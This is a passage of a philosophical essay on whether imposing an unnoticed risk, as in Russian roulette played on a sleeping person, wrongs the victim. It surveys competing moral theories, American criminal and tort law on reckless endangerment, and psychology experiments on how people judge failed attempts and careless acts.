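The remaining two theories develop the everyday answer that the shooter "could have killed" the victim. Parr and Slavny observe that if an act is wrong, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it. People can see this without first deciding what makes acts wrong in general. If it is wrong to burn a great painting, it is wrong to play with matches beside it, and we can explain why without appealing to anyone's wellbeing or autonomy. So Parr and Slavny think that an explanation of wrongful risks should draw on whatever makes the risked act wrong. The harm account and Oberdiek's autonomy account instead explain the wrong by a separate loss that the risk causes.

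They call their alternative the buck-passing account. On this account, when risking an act is wrong, it is wrong because the agent raises the probability of the facts that would make the act itself wrong. Shooting the sleeper would be wrong because, for example, it would end her life and take away everything she would have done with it. So pulling the trigger is wrong because, given the shooter's evidence, it raises the probability of those facts from roughly zero to one in six.

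This theory is more sensitive to degrees than the safety condition is. Three bullets raise the probability more than one does, and a risk of death counts for more than a risk of a bruise because the facts on the list are worse. But the theory has to use evidence-relative probability, since the chamber was in fact empty.

As stated, the account explains why the act was wrong but not why the sleeper has a complaint. One might add "it would violate her right to life" to the list, so that the shooter made a violation of her rights more likely. But making a violation more likely is not the same as committing one, just as making a fire more likely is not arson. A defender can add the principle that whoever would have been the victim of the wrong is also wronged by the risk of it. The principle is attractive, but it assumes the point in dispute, that the risk itself wronged the sleeper.

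Maheshwari also wants to explain the wrong of risking by the wrong of the act risked, but she objects that the list includes facts whose probability the shooter does not raise. Her main example is intention. Suppose a murder is wrong partly because the killer intends the victim's death. The shooter, who is playing for fun, does not intend to kill the sleeper, and pulling the trigger does not make that intention any more likely to form. If the shooter did intend to kill her, the intention would already exist, so it would count against the act as an actual fact and not as something the act made probable.

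Maheshwari grants that the account works in odd cases. If someone decides to toss a coin and to form an intention to kill only if it lands heads, tossing the coin raises the probability of the intention, but ordinary roulette is not like that. She makes the same point about contractualism. If killing is wrong because it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, the contractualist will say that such a principle forbids the roulette too. The shooter then breaks that principle, rather than only making a breach more likely.

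The objection is sound, and it probably applies to more than intentions. Shooting the sleeper would be wrong partly because she has not agreed to it. That was already true when the shooter came in, and spinning the cylinder did not make it any likelier. Still, the account seems repairable, with most of its content intact but some of its neatness lost. Parr and Slavny say that intentions that make an act wrong also explain why risking that act is wrong. They could let facts that already hold count directly and use probabilities only for the others.

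Maheshwari's other objection is that the account is uninformative. Risking a killing may just be raising the probability of whatever makes killing wrong, in which case the account amounts to saying that risking is wrong because it is risky. This seems too harsh. Someone who asks why the shooter may not play learns something from the answer that the sleeper might lose her life, and would learn something different if a painting were at risk instead.

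### Maheshwari's revision

Maheshwari's own theory, the Simple Account, explains the wrongness of risking a killing directly by the general moral fact that killing is wrong. Although a particular killing can be wrong only if someone dies, the general fact holds even when no one does.

Maheshwari compares the shooter to a person who tries to do something and fails. Following the philosopher Matthew Hanser, she suggests that we can judge an unfinished act by what it could have become. A man whose pen runs dry halfway through forging a signature was already acting wrongly, because forgery is wrong. Something similar holds for the shooter, even one who isn't trying to kill anyone, because pulling the trigger could have become a killing. Intentions are no longer a problem, since on this account the shooter can act wrongly without making anything more probable. The fake gun isn't a problem either.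 Maheshwari thinks the wrongness of killing explains why it is wrong to impose a risk that exists only relative to the shooter's evidence.

This account is simple, but the general fact it relies on does not distinguish permissible risks from impermissible ones. Killing is also wrong when a careful driver sets off for work, yet the driver's risk is permissible. Maheshwari recognizes this, saying that it is fine to give a starving person food that carries a trivial chance of poisoning him, but not if the poisoning is nearly certain. She therefore accepts that the wrongness of a risk depends partly on its size, and her account applies only "when it is wrong" to take the risk. But then the explanation of why this shooter acted wrongly must include the probability of harm, which makes it look more like Parr and Slavny's than the formula suggests. Maheshwari regards their account as one of several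 more detailed explanations that hers allows.

A general fact about what wrongs people does not always carry over to failed attempts, so replacing "killing is wrong" with "killing someone wrongs that person" may not explain the sleeper's complaint. Lying to a friend wrongs the friend. But if a man rings his friend to lie to her and the line is dead, it is far from clear that he has wronged her, though he has behaved badly. The sleeper's complaint seems much firmer than the friend's, presumably because the sleeper's life was at stake, and the Simple Account does not explain that difference.

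Maheshwari thinks her explanation can be true alongside accounts that find something wrong in the risk itself, such as a loss of freedom or the power that one person exercises over another, so it is reasonable to combine the theories. The badness of death explains why the gamble was so serious, and Kumar's legitimate expectations, or Bowen's duty of care, explain why the sleeper in particular may object to it. This combination requires the claim that people owe it to one another not to gamble with each other's lives, as well as not to kill, but it doesn't require risk itself to be a harm.

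### Unaware victims in law

American criminal law can punish the shooter even if nobody was injured or frightened. The standard model is section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for legislatures. It covers anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* uses that wording, as does a federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Recklessly endangering another person* (2025). The regulation also presumes recklessness and danger when a person knowingly points a firearm at someone, even if he thought it was unloaded. Guam's statute lists section 211.2 among its sources, and the official comment in PolicyRisk's *Reckless Conduct; Defined and Punished* explains that the provision replaced older ones on life-threatening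 conduct that happened to injure nobody.

Some of these laws go further and cover the blank cartridge. In Vermont, according to WomensLaw's *Recklessly endangering another person*, the presumption applies whether or not the gun was loaded. According to Justia's *State v. Meier*, a North Dakota court decided in 1988 that a person can be guilty of reckless endangerment even if the conduct put nobody in actual danger. Here the criminal law is closer to Kumar than to Bowen. But if someone who endangered nobody can be convicted, the offence does not require a victim with a complaint. The state brings the charge, and the offence is usually minor, with a maximum of a year in prison in Vermont.

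Tort law suits the sleeper's own complaint better, because the injured party sues in her own name. But she has no claim for assault, the obvious tort, because she never expected a shot. American courts generally follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law. Its section 21, which a Utah court quotes in CALI's *Revisiting Assault and Battery*, requires that the victim be "put in such imminent apprehension" of a harmful or offensive contact. The Alaska Bar Association's *Torts Grader's Guide* (2003) applies the rule to a guard who points his gun at a man called John, who has a valid claim because he expected a shot.

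Unlike assault, battery does not require awareness. University of Western Ontario course notes give the example of a blow from behind, which is a battery but not an assault. But battery does require contact, and the notes add that there is no such thing as an attempted tort. If the muzzle had brushed the sleeper's hair, she might have had a claim for the touch. Trespass to land requires no damage either, so you could sue the man who napped in your bed. If a stranger had pulled the trigger, the sleeper could sue him for entering her bedroom but not, on any of these grounds, for pulling the trigger.

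Negligence law covers dangerous conduct only when it causes harm. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) lists the four usual elements of a claim: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the claimant suffered harm, and the breach caused that harm. In one of the paper's examples, a railway company negligently exposed a pipe fitter named Michael Buckley to asbestos for three years. He sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of medical checks, but in 1997 the Supreme Court rejected both claims because he had no symptoms. In 2008 the Oregon Supreme Court likewise dismissed a smoker's claim that cigarettes had raised her risk of lung cancer. Courts sometimes avoid the requirement by finding another harm, such as anxiety, but that doesn't help someone who never learns of the danger.

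Adar and Perry propose to drop the harm requirement, so that anyone could sue over a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. They argue that exposing a person to such a risk is already a moral wrong between the two parties, so it is unfair that the victim has no redress unless the risk turns into an injury. They do not argue that risk is itself a harm, and they criticise attempts to blur the two. They also find the present law incoherent, because it imposes a duty to take care and then treats a breach of that duty as no concern of the person who was owed it. Finally, they argue that waiting for injuries is inefficient when courts could discourage the dangerous conduct beforehand.

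The existing rule requiring an injury is weak evidence against the sleeper's complaint. According to Jotwell's review, Oberdiek thinks imposing a risk is wrong unless something justifies it, but accepts that private law may leave such wrongs without a remedy, as it does many others. Courts may also require an injury for practical reasons, such as limiting the number of lawsuits.

The remedies that Adar and Perry consider include injunctions, nominal damages, punitive damages and damages based on the size of the risk. An injunction would not help the sleeper, because the shooter has already finished the game. Nominal damages, a token sum that records the violation of a right, would suit a wrong without harm rather well, and punitive damages could reflect how serious the wrong was. But she could claim either only if she found out what the shooter had done.

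## The hundred thousand revolvers and the toaster: is the verdict only about the shooter?

A court that convicts someone of reckless endangerment when nobody was in danger is punishing a way of behaving. People who condemn the shooter may be doing much the same, even if they believe they are thinking of the sleeper. This is the agent-focused account. Its best argument comes from Heidi Hurd, the legal philosopher who called it circular to treat the risk of a wrong as a wrong. Hurd and Moore (2002) make the argument in *Negligence in the Air* while attacking a theory about the limits of liability for negligence.

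Hurd and Moore hold that there is no objective risk. Risk is always relative to what somebody knows, so the figure of one in six describes the shooter's knowledge, not anything that happened to the sleeper. To "hit" a person with a risk, they write, is "literally to hit the other with nothing at all". They conclude that people who take unreasonable risks are *culpable*, because they acted badly given what they knew, but that culpability differs from *wrongdoing*, which violates someone's rights. On their view, our rights protect us from harm, so a risk violates them only if the harm occurs.

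On this view, wrongdoing depends on luck. Hurd and Moore say that if an act is going to injure someone, that is already a fact when the agent acts, even if nobody knows it yet. A shooter would therefore violate the sleeper's rights by pulling the trigger only if the gun was about to fire, though the shooter would be equally culpable either way. They allow that a risk can harm its victim by causing fright, but the sleeper was not frightened.

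They argue that good consequences can justify risking a death, as when a city allows tower blocks or raises a speed limit, but cannot justify causing one intentionally. This is one of their reasons for thinking that our strictest duties concern harm. The comparison is uneven because the killer wants someone to die and the city does not, so the killer's intention may explain the contrast. The benefits of tower blocks also do nothing to justify Russian roulette.

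Their claim about risk is more persuasive, and it fits the harm account's trouble with the stopped cylinder. But it supports the agent-focused account only if people have rights solely against harm, and the man who naps in a stranger's bed seems to violate a right without harming anyone. Placani argues against Hurd that an act can be wrongful as well as culpable before any harm occurs, because someone who acts in order to harm acts for a wrong reason. But by "wrongful" Placani means that the balance of reasons is against the act. A follower of Hurd could accept that the shooter's act is wrongful in this sense and still deny that the sleeper has a complaint.

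### Thomson's doubts

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) discusses a case almost identical to the sleeper's, in which she plays Russian roulette on a man who survives and never finds out. She sees no reason to think that she harmed him. A small chance of dying is not a harm just because people would rather have a bruise. She then asks whether he has a claim (a right that she owes it to him to respect) against her imposing the risk on him.

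Thomson's doubts come mainly from another case, in which a man clearing his land throws a log onto the highway. A neighbour who walks there every morning sees it in time. If everybody has a claim against every risk of harm, the man infringed the claims of the neighbour, of people who use the road occasionally, and even of someone in Hong Kong who might have flown in and tripped. Thomson would prefer a theory of rights that did not imply this. She considers limiting the claim to high risks, but then asks how high the risk must be. It is also unclear what risk the log posed, since the neighbour might have bruised himself, broken an arm or broken his neck.

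These difficulties hardly affect the sleeper's case. Thomson grants that the roulette case is clearer, because the harm is death and its probability is the number of bullets divided by the number of chambers. Uncertainty about where high risks begin is no reason to doubt that one in six is high. Her remaining reason is that we don't need a claim to explain why the roulette was wrong. She says it was wrong because it imposed a high risk of harm on the man and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible.

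Thomson condemns the act itself, because of the danger to its victim, so she does not hold the agent-focused account. She denies only that the act infringed a claim of the victim's. She also rejects the idea that people act wrongly only when they are at fault. In one of her examples, a man comes home at nine and flips his light switch, as he does every evening. Through coincidences nobody could have predicted, this sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. Thomson thinks he ought not to have flipped the switch, and that he infringed the neighbour's claim, though he was not to blame. In her view, what a person ought to do depends on the facts, whether or not he knows them. It would be weird, she says, to tell him that flipping the switch will violate his neighbour's right if we explain the danger to him, but won't if we keep quiet.

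A defender of the agent-focused account can use this view of "ought" against Thomson. On this view, the man acted wrongly because of what the switch was going to do, but the shooter's trigger was going to do nothing. Thomson can reply that the shooter's act was the whole game, including spinning the cylinder. But in another version of the switch story, where the neighbour happens to be out of the way, she counts coincidences already in place as part of the danger. It is unclear why she should not also count the position of the cylinder, which was set before the trigger moved.

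The agent-focused account is strongest when it combines Hurd's view of risk with Thomson's view of "ought." On these views, the facts gave the shooter no reason not to pull the trigger, and the one-in-six risk existed only relative to what the shooter knew. If so, only the shooter's willingness to pull the trigger is left to condemn. One possible reply is that the facts alone don't settle what people ought to do. According to Jotwell's review, Oberdiek argues against Thomson that moral duties are supposed to guide action, so they must take account of how little people can know. By the standard of a reasonable person who does not know where the bullet is, the shooter ought not to have pulled the trigger.

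Scanlon's distinction between whether an act is permissible and what it reveals about the person who does it may also make the agent-focused account seem less strange. A man who visits his sick aunt only to stay in her will is doing something permissible for a contemptible reason. Smith cites Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* among works that draw this line sharply, using intentions and reasons to assess the agent and not the act. Perhaps the trigger pull was similar, in that it did nothing to anyone but revealed something dreadful about the shooter. The distinction also lets us test this suggestion. If the verdict is only about the shooter's attitude, it should remain when we change the act but keep the attitude, and disappear when we remove the bad attitude.

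### One bullet among a hundred thousand revolvers

Suppose the shooter has 100,000 revolvers, and only one contains a bullet. He picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at the sleeper's head and pulls the trigger. There are 600,000 chambers and one bullet, so the chance of killing her is one in 600,000. Smith uses this case against the idea that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. If the threshold were one in 500,000, for instance, this game would not violate her rights, yet it still seems to.

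Smith compares the revolver game with making toast. Using a toaster carries a tiny chance of a fire that kills a neighbour, which he puts on the order of one in billions. The game with 100,000 revolvers is much more dangerous than that, but a billion revolvers would bring the chance down to one in six billion. Smith thinks that however many revolvers there are, the game, unlike making toast, has the same signs of a violated right as the original case. Pleasure could not justify the game, and force and punishment could be appropriate responses to it.

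This seems at first to favour the agent-focused account. People still condemn the player after we remove nearly all the danger, so perhaps they were never responding to the danger.

Some of the reaction may come from disbelief, since a bystander who saw a man pointing a revolver at a sleeping woman would not trust him about the other 99,999. Smith is also inclined to think even extreme force could be justified. That is doubtful if the odds are known for certain, because bystanders who killed every player would kill about 600,000 for each victim they saved. Still, it would surely be all right to grab the player's arm, but not the arm of a neighbour making toast.

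Nozick thought that roulette, unlike trains and mines, is not valuable enough to be worth its risk. Smith doubts that social value can explain the difference between roulette and making toast. If toasters were rare and hardly anyone cared about them, making toast would still be nothing like playing roulette on someone. And if a society treasured a custom of low-risk roulette, as the villagers in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery* treasure their yearly killing, that would hardly make it acceptable.

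### Playing roulette for toast

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, explains the difference by the player's intentions. He defends a right against all risks of harm, even tiny ones, but denies that rights are absolute, so his view doesn't forbid most of daily life. For example, if you suddenly need a drug to survive and your neighbour, who has plenty, is away, you may take what you need from his supply, but you must compensate him later. In general, McCarthy thinks you may infringe a right when the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a little good is enough to justify a tiny risk.

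However, this seems to justify roulette with enough chambers. McCarthy imagines driving every Sunday purely for pleasure, which exposes a man who lives by the road to a one-in-a-million chance of death. He could get the same pleasure by playing roulette on the man with one bullet in a million chambers. The risk and the benefit are the same in both cases, yet many people think that only the drive is permissible. McCarthy suggests that this is because they distinguish between intending something bad and merely foreseeing it. The roulette player wants to put the man at risk, whereas the driver only knows that he is doing so. McCarthy says that a theory of rights can easily include intentions if they do affect what is permissible.

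McCarthy thinks that both the player and the driver infringe a right, so he does not accept the agent-focused account. But he too uses the player's state of mind to explain why the roulette is worse than the drive, and Smith has two cases against this explanation.

In one case, a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers to make him toast if he will play a round of low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He doesn't want to endanger the neighbour and would be just as happy to get the toast some other way. Smith thinks this is hardly better than playing for the sake of the risk. One might say the man still intends the risk as a means to the toast, but Smith replies that the man uses the roulette exactly as other people use a toaster, knowing it is slightly dangerous and wanting only breakfast.

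In the other case, a man switches on his working toaster solely to expose his neighbour to the tiny risk of a fatal fire. His motive is vicious, and the neighbour would be disturbed to learn of it. But Smith thinks the man probably acts permissibly, and that even if he doesn't, what he does is nowhere near as bad as low-risk roulette. If the neighbour broke the man's fingers, or even smashed the toaster, our sympathies would switch to the man.

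The man who plays for toast is good evidence against McCarthy but not against every agent-focused account. He does not want to endanger anyone, but he is callous enough to aim a revolver at someone's head for a slice of toast. Smith himself says that being willing to impose this risk for a trivial reward is little better than wanting to impose it, and willingness is an attitude too. The malicious toaster is harder for an agent-focused account to explain, because his attitude to his neighbour is at least as bad as the gambler's, and with enough revolvers the danger is the same. If the verdict depended only on attitude, people should condemn the two men about equally and be equally ready to stop them.

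A defender might answer that nobody can really set out to kill a neighbour with a toaster, so the man is more of a crank than a menace. That may soften our view of him a little, but it doesn't explain why we wouldn't stop him from using the toaster.

### What would normally happen

Smith's own explanation is that the two acts differ in risk, though not in probability. He distinguishes probabilistic risk from *normic risk*, which depends on how abnormal it would be for the act to lead to harm. He calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation beyond the act itself. If the winning lottery numbers are 10, 7, 13, 8, 25 and 19, nobody has to explain why those numbers came up, since some set of numbers had to. Likewise, the bullet had to be in some chamber, and the one that lines up with the barrel is as normal a place for it as any other. If the gun killed the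 sleeper, the death would need no special explanation, however many revolvers there had been.

If a neighbour died because someone made toast, people would want an explanation. There might have been faulty wiring, something flammable near the toaster, and a reason the person who made the toast didn't put the fire out or raise the alarm.

Smith makes this more exact by ranking possible worlds, or complete ways things might have gone, by how normal they are. The most normal worlds have rank zero, the next most normal rank one, and so on. The normic risk of an act depends on how many ranks separate the most normal worlds in which someone performs it from the most normal worlds in which it causes harm. The smaller the gap, the greater the risk. For roulette the gap is zero, so the normic risk is at its maximum, whether there is one revolver or a billion. For toast the gap is large. Smith proposes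 that people have a right that others not expose them to a high normic risk of harm, which the roulette violates and the toast does not. He thinks the same idea solves a puzzle about small risks to many people, such as McCarthy's example of a chemical poured into a river.

He does not want to replace probability. Doubling the number of revolvers halves the risk in one ordinary sense, which may be why playing with many revolvers is somewhat less bad than playing with one. He admits that it may seem mysterious why anyone should have a right against normic risk in particular. His tentative answer is that the roulette player would be fully responsible for a death, however unlikely it was, while a person who caused a death by making toast would not be, because the death would be partly due to faulty wiring or some other circumstance that the person knew nothing about and could not control.

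If we describe the shooter's act as pulling the trigger with an empty chamber next in line, then on Smith's account it would be very abnormal for the sleeper to die. Smith therefore needs a description that leaves out where the cylinder stopped, and he concedes that a complete theory would need a principled way of choosing descriptions.

Another difficulty arises if a manufacturer announces that exactly one of the billion toasters it has sold has a fault that will cause a fatal fire next door the next time someone uses it. The faulty toaster has to be in some kitchen, just as the bullet had to be in some chamber, so the normic risk of making toast now seems maximal. Perhaps the owners should wait for a recall, but it is hard to believe that each of them would be doing something like playing roulette if they made toast first. If that is right, normalcy does not fully explain the difference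 between the two acts, and we may also need to ask, as Kumar does, what general principles people could accept for toasters and for revolvers.

Smith's objection to explaining the difference by intention does not depend on his account of risk. His two cases show that people's judgements about low-risk roulette do not closely follow either the probability of death or the player's motives.

### The same danger from someone else

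All the roulette players so far had something wrong with their attitude. We can see how much of the verdict depends on that attitude by keeping the danger fixed and changing the person. The first three versions below have the same revolver, spin and empty chamber as the sleeper case.

In the first version, her housemate does all this while sleepwalking. Nobody would blame him, unless he knew that he did such things at night and left the gun within reach. She also seems to have no complaint against him, since he could not have given her anything she was owed.

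Suppose that a theatre has lent the housemate a real revolver by mistake, and that he is awake but reasonably believes it is a toy. This reverses the case of the blank cartridge, where the evidence pointed to a danger that did not exist. He is not to blame here either, but theories disagree about whether he wronged the sleeper. On Kumar's view he did not, because he had no evidence of any risk. On Bowen's safety condition he may well have violated her right, because the gun could easily have killed her. Thomson's view implies that he did something he ought not to have done but did not infringe any claim of hers. On Hurd and Moore's view there is nothing to object to, because he was not culpable and did no harm.

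Hurd (2016), in *The Innocence of Negligence*, argues that inadvertent negligence is not morally blameworthy. If so, a housemate who should have checked the gun but carelessly never considered that it might be real would also be innocent. Many people would disagree and think the sleeper could at least object to his carelessness.

The housemate would be horrified to learn what he had nearly done. Thomson thinks this reaction is rational, unlike that of a neurotic who shudders at the thought that there could have been a very thin baby under his doormat. But the housemate's horror does not show that he wronged the sleeper. Thomson also imagines going to bed early and finding in the morning that someone had left a baby on her doorstep, where it froze to death. She would rightly feel terrible, although she infringed no claim of the baby's.

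In another version, a criminal threatens to kill the housemate's daughter unless he plays one round on the sleeper. He knows exactly what he is doing, but most people would blame him much less and mostly blame the criminal. The sleeper clearly has a complaint against the criminal. It is harder to say whether she has one against the housemate, and McCarthy finds our intuitions "quite murky" about compensation in many cases where someone infringes a right under coercion or without meaning to.

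Finally, suppose there is no gun, and an undetected heart condition gives the sleeper a one-in-six chance of dying that night. Nobody is to blame and she has no complaint against anyone, but a doctor who learned of the danger would still have a strong reason to wake her.

The table gives the answers most people would probably accept for each version. The last column is about a bystander who knows about the danger but not where the bullet is or whether her heart will fail.

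| Source of the danger | Blame | The sleeper's complaint | May a bystander step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter playing for fun | Severe | Yes, against the shooter | Yes, with force if necessary |
| Sleepwalker | None | None against him | Yes, with force if necessary |
| Housemate who reasonably thinks the gun is a toy | None | Disputed | Yes, with force if a warning would come too late |
| Coerced housemate | Reduced, and mostly the criminal's | Yes, against the criminal; unclear against the housemate | Yes, with force if necessary |
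| Heart condition | None | None | Yes, by getting help |

Blame changes the most across the cases. The sleeper's complaint also changes, because whether she can complain about someone depends on what he knew and why he acted, so the agent-focused account is partly right. A bystander may intervene in every case, even against someone innocent. The amount of force she may use might vary, since she should probably accept more danger to herself to avoid injuring a sleepwalker.

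### Defending the sleeper

If only the shooter's character were at issue, it would be hard to explain why anyone may use force to protect the sleeper. Thomson, in *Self-Defense*, describes a villain who drives a truck at you in a meadow and turns whenever you turn. You may defend yourself against him, and you could do so even if he were steering in his sleep. And if a bystander could see that the revolver's next chamber was empty, she would have no good reason to break the shooter's arm to prevent a click, even though his character would be just as bad. So the permission to use force depends on the danger as it appears to the person intervening, not on the agent's faults.

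McCarthy argues for a right against risk by considering when we may use defensive force. People ought not to be rude, but we may not use force to stop them. He suggests that defensive force is permissible only against impermissible infringements of rights. Since we may use force to stop someone playing roulette on another person, the roulette must infringe one of the victim's rights.

This argument is too quick, because the right may simply be the right not to be killed. The bystander has to act before anyone knows whether the gun will fire, which is also why she may stop the sleepwalker. A defender of the agent-focused account can accept this and say that once the hammer has fallen on an empty chamber, the sleeper is no longer in danger and only the shooter's fault remains.

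A more revealing test is who may complain about the force afterwards. Suppose the neighbour who breaks the shooter's arm to stop the game then opens the revolver and finds that the chamber was empty, so the sleeper would have been fine. Even so, few people would think the shooter can complain about his arm. If she had broken the sleepwalker's arm instead, she would have done nothing wrong, but it would seem decent to apologise and perhaps pay his medical bills.

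Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable to defensive harm, meaning that he loses the right not to suffer it. Burri, in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, asks whether someone can become liable by doing something permissible but foreseeably risky that later threatens unjustified harm. Burri argues that it is hard to draw a line on this basis between a conscientious driver and a homeowner who had no idea that he was endangering anyone, though the two seem different. Neither could foresee the harm if "foreseeable" implies fault, and both could if it only means "conceivable". The housemate with the toy gun raises a similar problem. The shooter does not, because the shooter knew about the bullet and had no excuse.

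A bad attitude is not enough to make someone liable. The man who switched on his toaster to endanger his neighbour was culpable, but he would have a serious complaint if the neighbour broke his fingers. A defender of the agent-focused account will say that the shooter is liable because he was culpable, but must add that his fault lay in doing something that, as far as anyone in the room knew, might well have killed the sleeper.

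With that addition, the agent-focused account is much closer to the wronging account. On both accounts, the shooter was at fault for gambling with the sleeper's life and so cannot complain about the broken arm. The accounts still differ on whether the sleeper can complain about the gamble. But the neighbour broke the shooter's arm on the sleeper's behalf, and it would be odd if the shooter had lost the right to object to that while the sleeper had nothing to object to herself.

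## The sugar taken for poison: experiments on judging acts that hurt no one

Philosophers who discuss the sleeper often appeal to what most people would say about her, usually without surveying anyone. Psychologists have asked thousands of people similar questions about other cases. In the best known, a woman called Grace is fetching coffee for a co-worker and finds a container of powder labelled "toxic". She thinks the powder is poison and spoons some into the co-worker's cup. But the powder is sugar, and the co-worker drinks the coffee and is fine.

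In 2007, the psychologists Liane Young, Fiery Cushman, Marc Hauser and Rebecca Saxe used stories like this one in a brain-imaging study. Each story had four versions (Tsoi, 2018). Grace believes the powder is either poison or sugar, and it is in fact one or the other. Young and Waytz (2013) report that across studies of this kind, people gave more weight to what Grace believed and intended than to what happened to her co-worker. The outcome still made some difference. Young (2011) notes that people judge Grace more harshly when she poisons her co-worker by mistake than when she serves sugar, although she meant well both times.

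The scans suggest that a failed poisoning is fairly easy to judge. According to Young and Saxe (2008), the brain regions used to think about other people's beliefs were active for all four versions. But *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) reports that signs of mental conflict appeared only for accidents, in which someone with innocent intentions does real damage. Mental effort also seems to matter for judging accidents. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people whose minds were busy with something else judged accidents more harshly, but did not change their judgements of failed attempts.

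Grace's sugar, like the blank cartridge, could not have hurt anyone. People condemn her anyway, so their condemnation does not depend on any real danger to the co-worker. This supports what Rowe, and Parr and Slavny, say about ordinary judgement. But Grace thinks she is poisoning someone, whereas the shooter thinks the gun probably won't fire, and may hope it won't.

### Belief, desire and outcome

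Cushman's own experiments separated believing that an act will hurt someone from wanting it to. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. She either thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand or thinks it won't, and she either wants to burn it or doesn't. Then the partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time. These three differences make eight versions of the story. Cushman wrote eight such stories, and each volunteer read one version of each. He asked one group of 160 people how wrong the behaviour was, and other groups of 160 whether it was permissible, how much blame the person deserved and how much punishment. The table gives the percentage of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

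| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Was it permissible? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much punishment? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

Whether anyone got hurt hardly affected how wrong people thought the act was, but it had a considerable effect on blame and punishment. Belief also mattered more than desire. Cushman finds this intuitive, since serving a guest a cake you believe is poisoned is wrong even if you don't want to hurt him. Similarly, the shooter who plays for the thrill knows of the danger but doesn't want the victim to die. However, Cushman's Jenny either thinks the metal will burn her partner or thinks it won't. Cushman did not test how people judge someone who thinks there is a one-in-six chance of harm.

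The 3 per cent also depends on the stories. Many of the injuries were things like a burnt hand or a broken ankle, and a death might have affected people's judgments more.

Judgments of wrongness and blame differed most when someone meant to cause harm and none occurred, with blame falling much further than wrongness. *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* (2017) replicated the basic difference and added an experiment on accidents, in which some participants were told to share the victim's pain. They punished the person who caused the accident more severely but did not think the act any more wrong. The sleeper feels no pain, so we should expect people to think the shooter's act nearly as wrong as if the gun had fired, but to want a lighter punishment. Sentencing can follow the same pattern. In Cushman's example of two equally drunk drivers in Massachusetts, the one who hits a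 tree can expect a $250 fine, while the one who kills a child faces at least two and a half years in prison.

Blame can also depend on harm the agent did not cause. In a further experiment, Cushman changed the ending in which Jenny's partner lets go, so that the partner then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. When Jenny had tried to burn her partner, people blamed and punished her less in this version than when the partner was unhurt. Cushman proposes that an injury makes people look for its cause, and that they partly clear Jenny when they find she did not cause it, whereas without an injury they don't look for a cause and judge her by her state of mind.

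Suppose the gun doesn't fire and the sleeper dies an hour later of an unrelated stroke. If this pattern holds, people would blame the shooter less than if the sleeper had woken up well. Yet the shooter exposed her to the same risk and broke the same duty to her in both cases, so blame ratings are a poor guide to what the shooter did to her. Ratings of wrongness are better, though they also fell slightly in Cushman's experiment.

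### The boy who stayed beside the bath

Grace and some of the Jennys mean to cause harm, but the published case closest to an unnoticed gamble is probably one about carelessness, in Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck*. Beth is running a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves him alone for five minutes. When she comes back, he is where she left him, and he enjoys his bath. Anna does exactly the same, but her son drowns.

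People condemned Beth even though her son was unharmed and too young to have known he was in danger. In an experiment with 566 participants, each of whom read about only one of the mothers, the average wrongness rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.17 for Beth's behaviour and 6.00 for Anna's. The gap was wider for punishment, at 3.15 for Beth and 4.60 for Anna.

Kneer and Machery think that people treat Anna more harshly mostly because they misjudge the odds. Participants who read that the boy drowned put the chance of an accident at 59 per cent on average, compared with 47 per cent among those who read that he was fine. The first group were also more likely to say that the mother should have known there was a high chance of an accident. When Kneer and Machery accounted for these differences, much of the outcome's effect on judgments of wrongness disappeared. In a replication about a toymaker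 who fails to test his paint for lead, the remaining effect on wrongness and blame was not statistically significant. The outcome still had a clear effect of its own on punishment.

If that is right, the outcome should matter even less in a story about Russian roulette. Everyone knows how many chambers the gun has, so it is harder to decide afterwards that death had been likely all along.

Kneer and Machery also showed both mothers to the same people and asked them to rate each. Of 95 participants, 89 per cent rated the two as equally wrong, 87 per cent as equally blameworthy and 96 per cent as equally permissible, but only 64 per cent gave them the same punishment. When 320 participants judged the toymaker case, the figures were 89, 83, 90 and 55 per cent. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* compared attempted and completed acts in the same way and found that 81 per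 cent of people judged them equally wrong, 83 per cent equally blameworthy and 64 per cent equally deserving of punishment.

These results conflict with Cushman's on blame, since he found that it behaves like punishment and Kneer and Machery found that it behaves like wrongness. It is also unclear which judgements to trust. People who see two mothers side by side may give equal ratings to avoid looking inconsistent, while people who see only one may be guessing the odds from the outcome. Kneer and Machery accept that everyday judgement is more like seeing only one, since people rarely compare what happened with what might have. For the sleeper case, the comparison seems the better guide, because the philosophical question is about an act whose odds we already know.

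Researchers neglected carelessness for a long time. Nobes et al. (2023) observe that most studies vary only intention and outcome. *Which Matters More* (2025) still used this design, adapting eight stories into versions with no harm, accidental harm, attempted harm and successful harm. Recklessness has had less attention than intention or outcome, although it is what the shooter is guilty of. In one experiment in *How information about perpetrators’ nature and nurture influences assessments of their character*, two people recklessly throw rocks, and one of them hits someone. The researchers predicted that the other thrower would still receive a small punishment. But someone is injured in this story too, even if not by the second thrower.

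The experiments show fairly well that people condemn dangerous acts that hurt nobody, and think them almost as wrong as acts that do hurt someone. All three accounts of the sleeper predict this. Beth's son may have suffered a risk harm, Beth may have broken a duty to him, or people may simply think she was a careless mother. Nobody asked the participants what, if anything, Beth had done *to* her son.

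### Seeing victims where there are none

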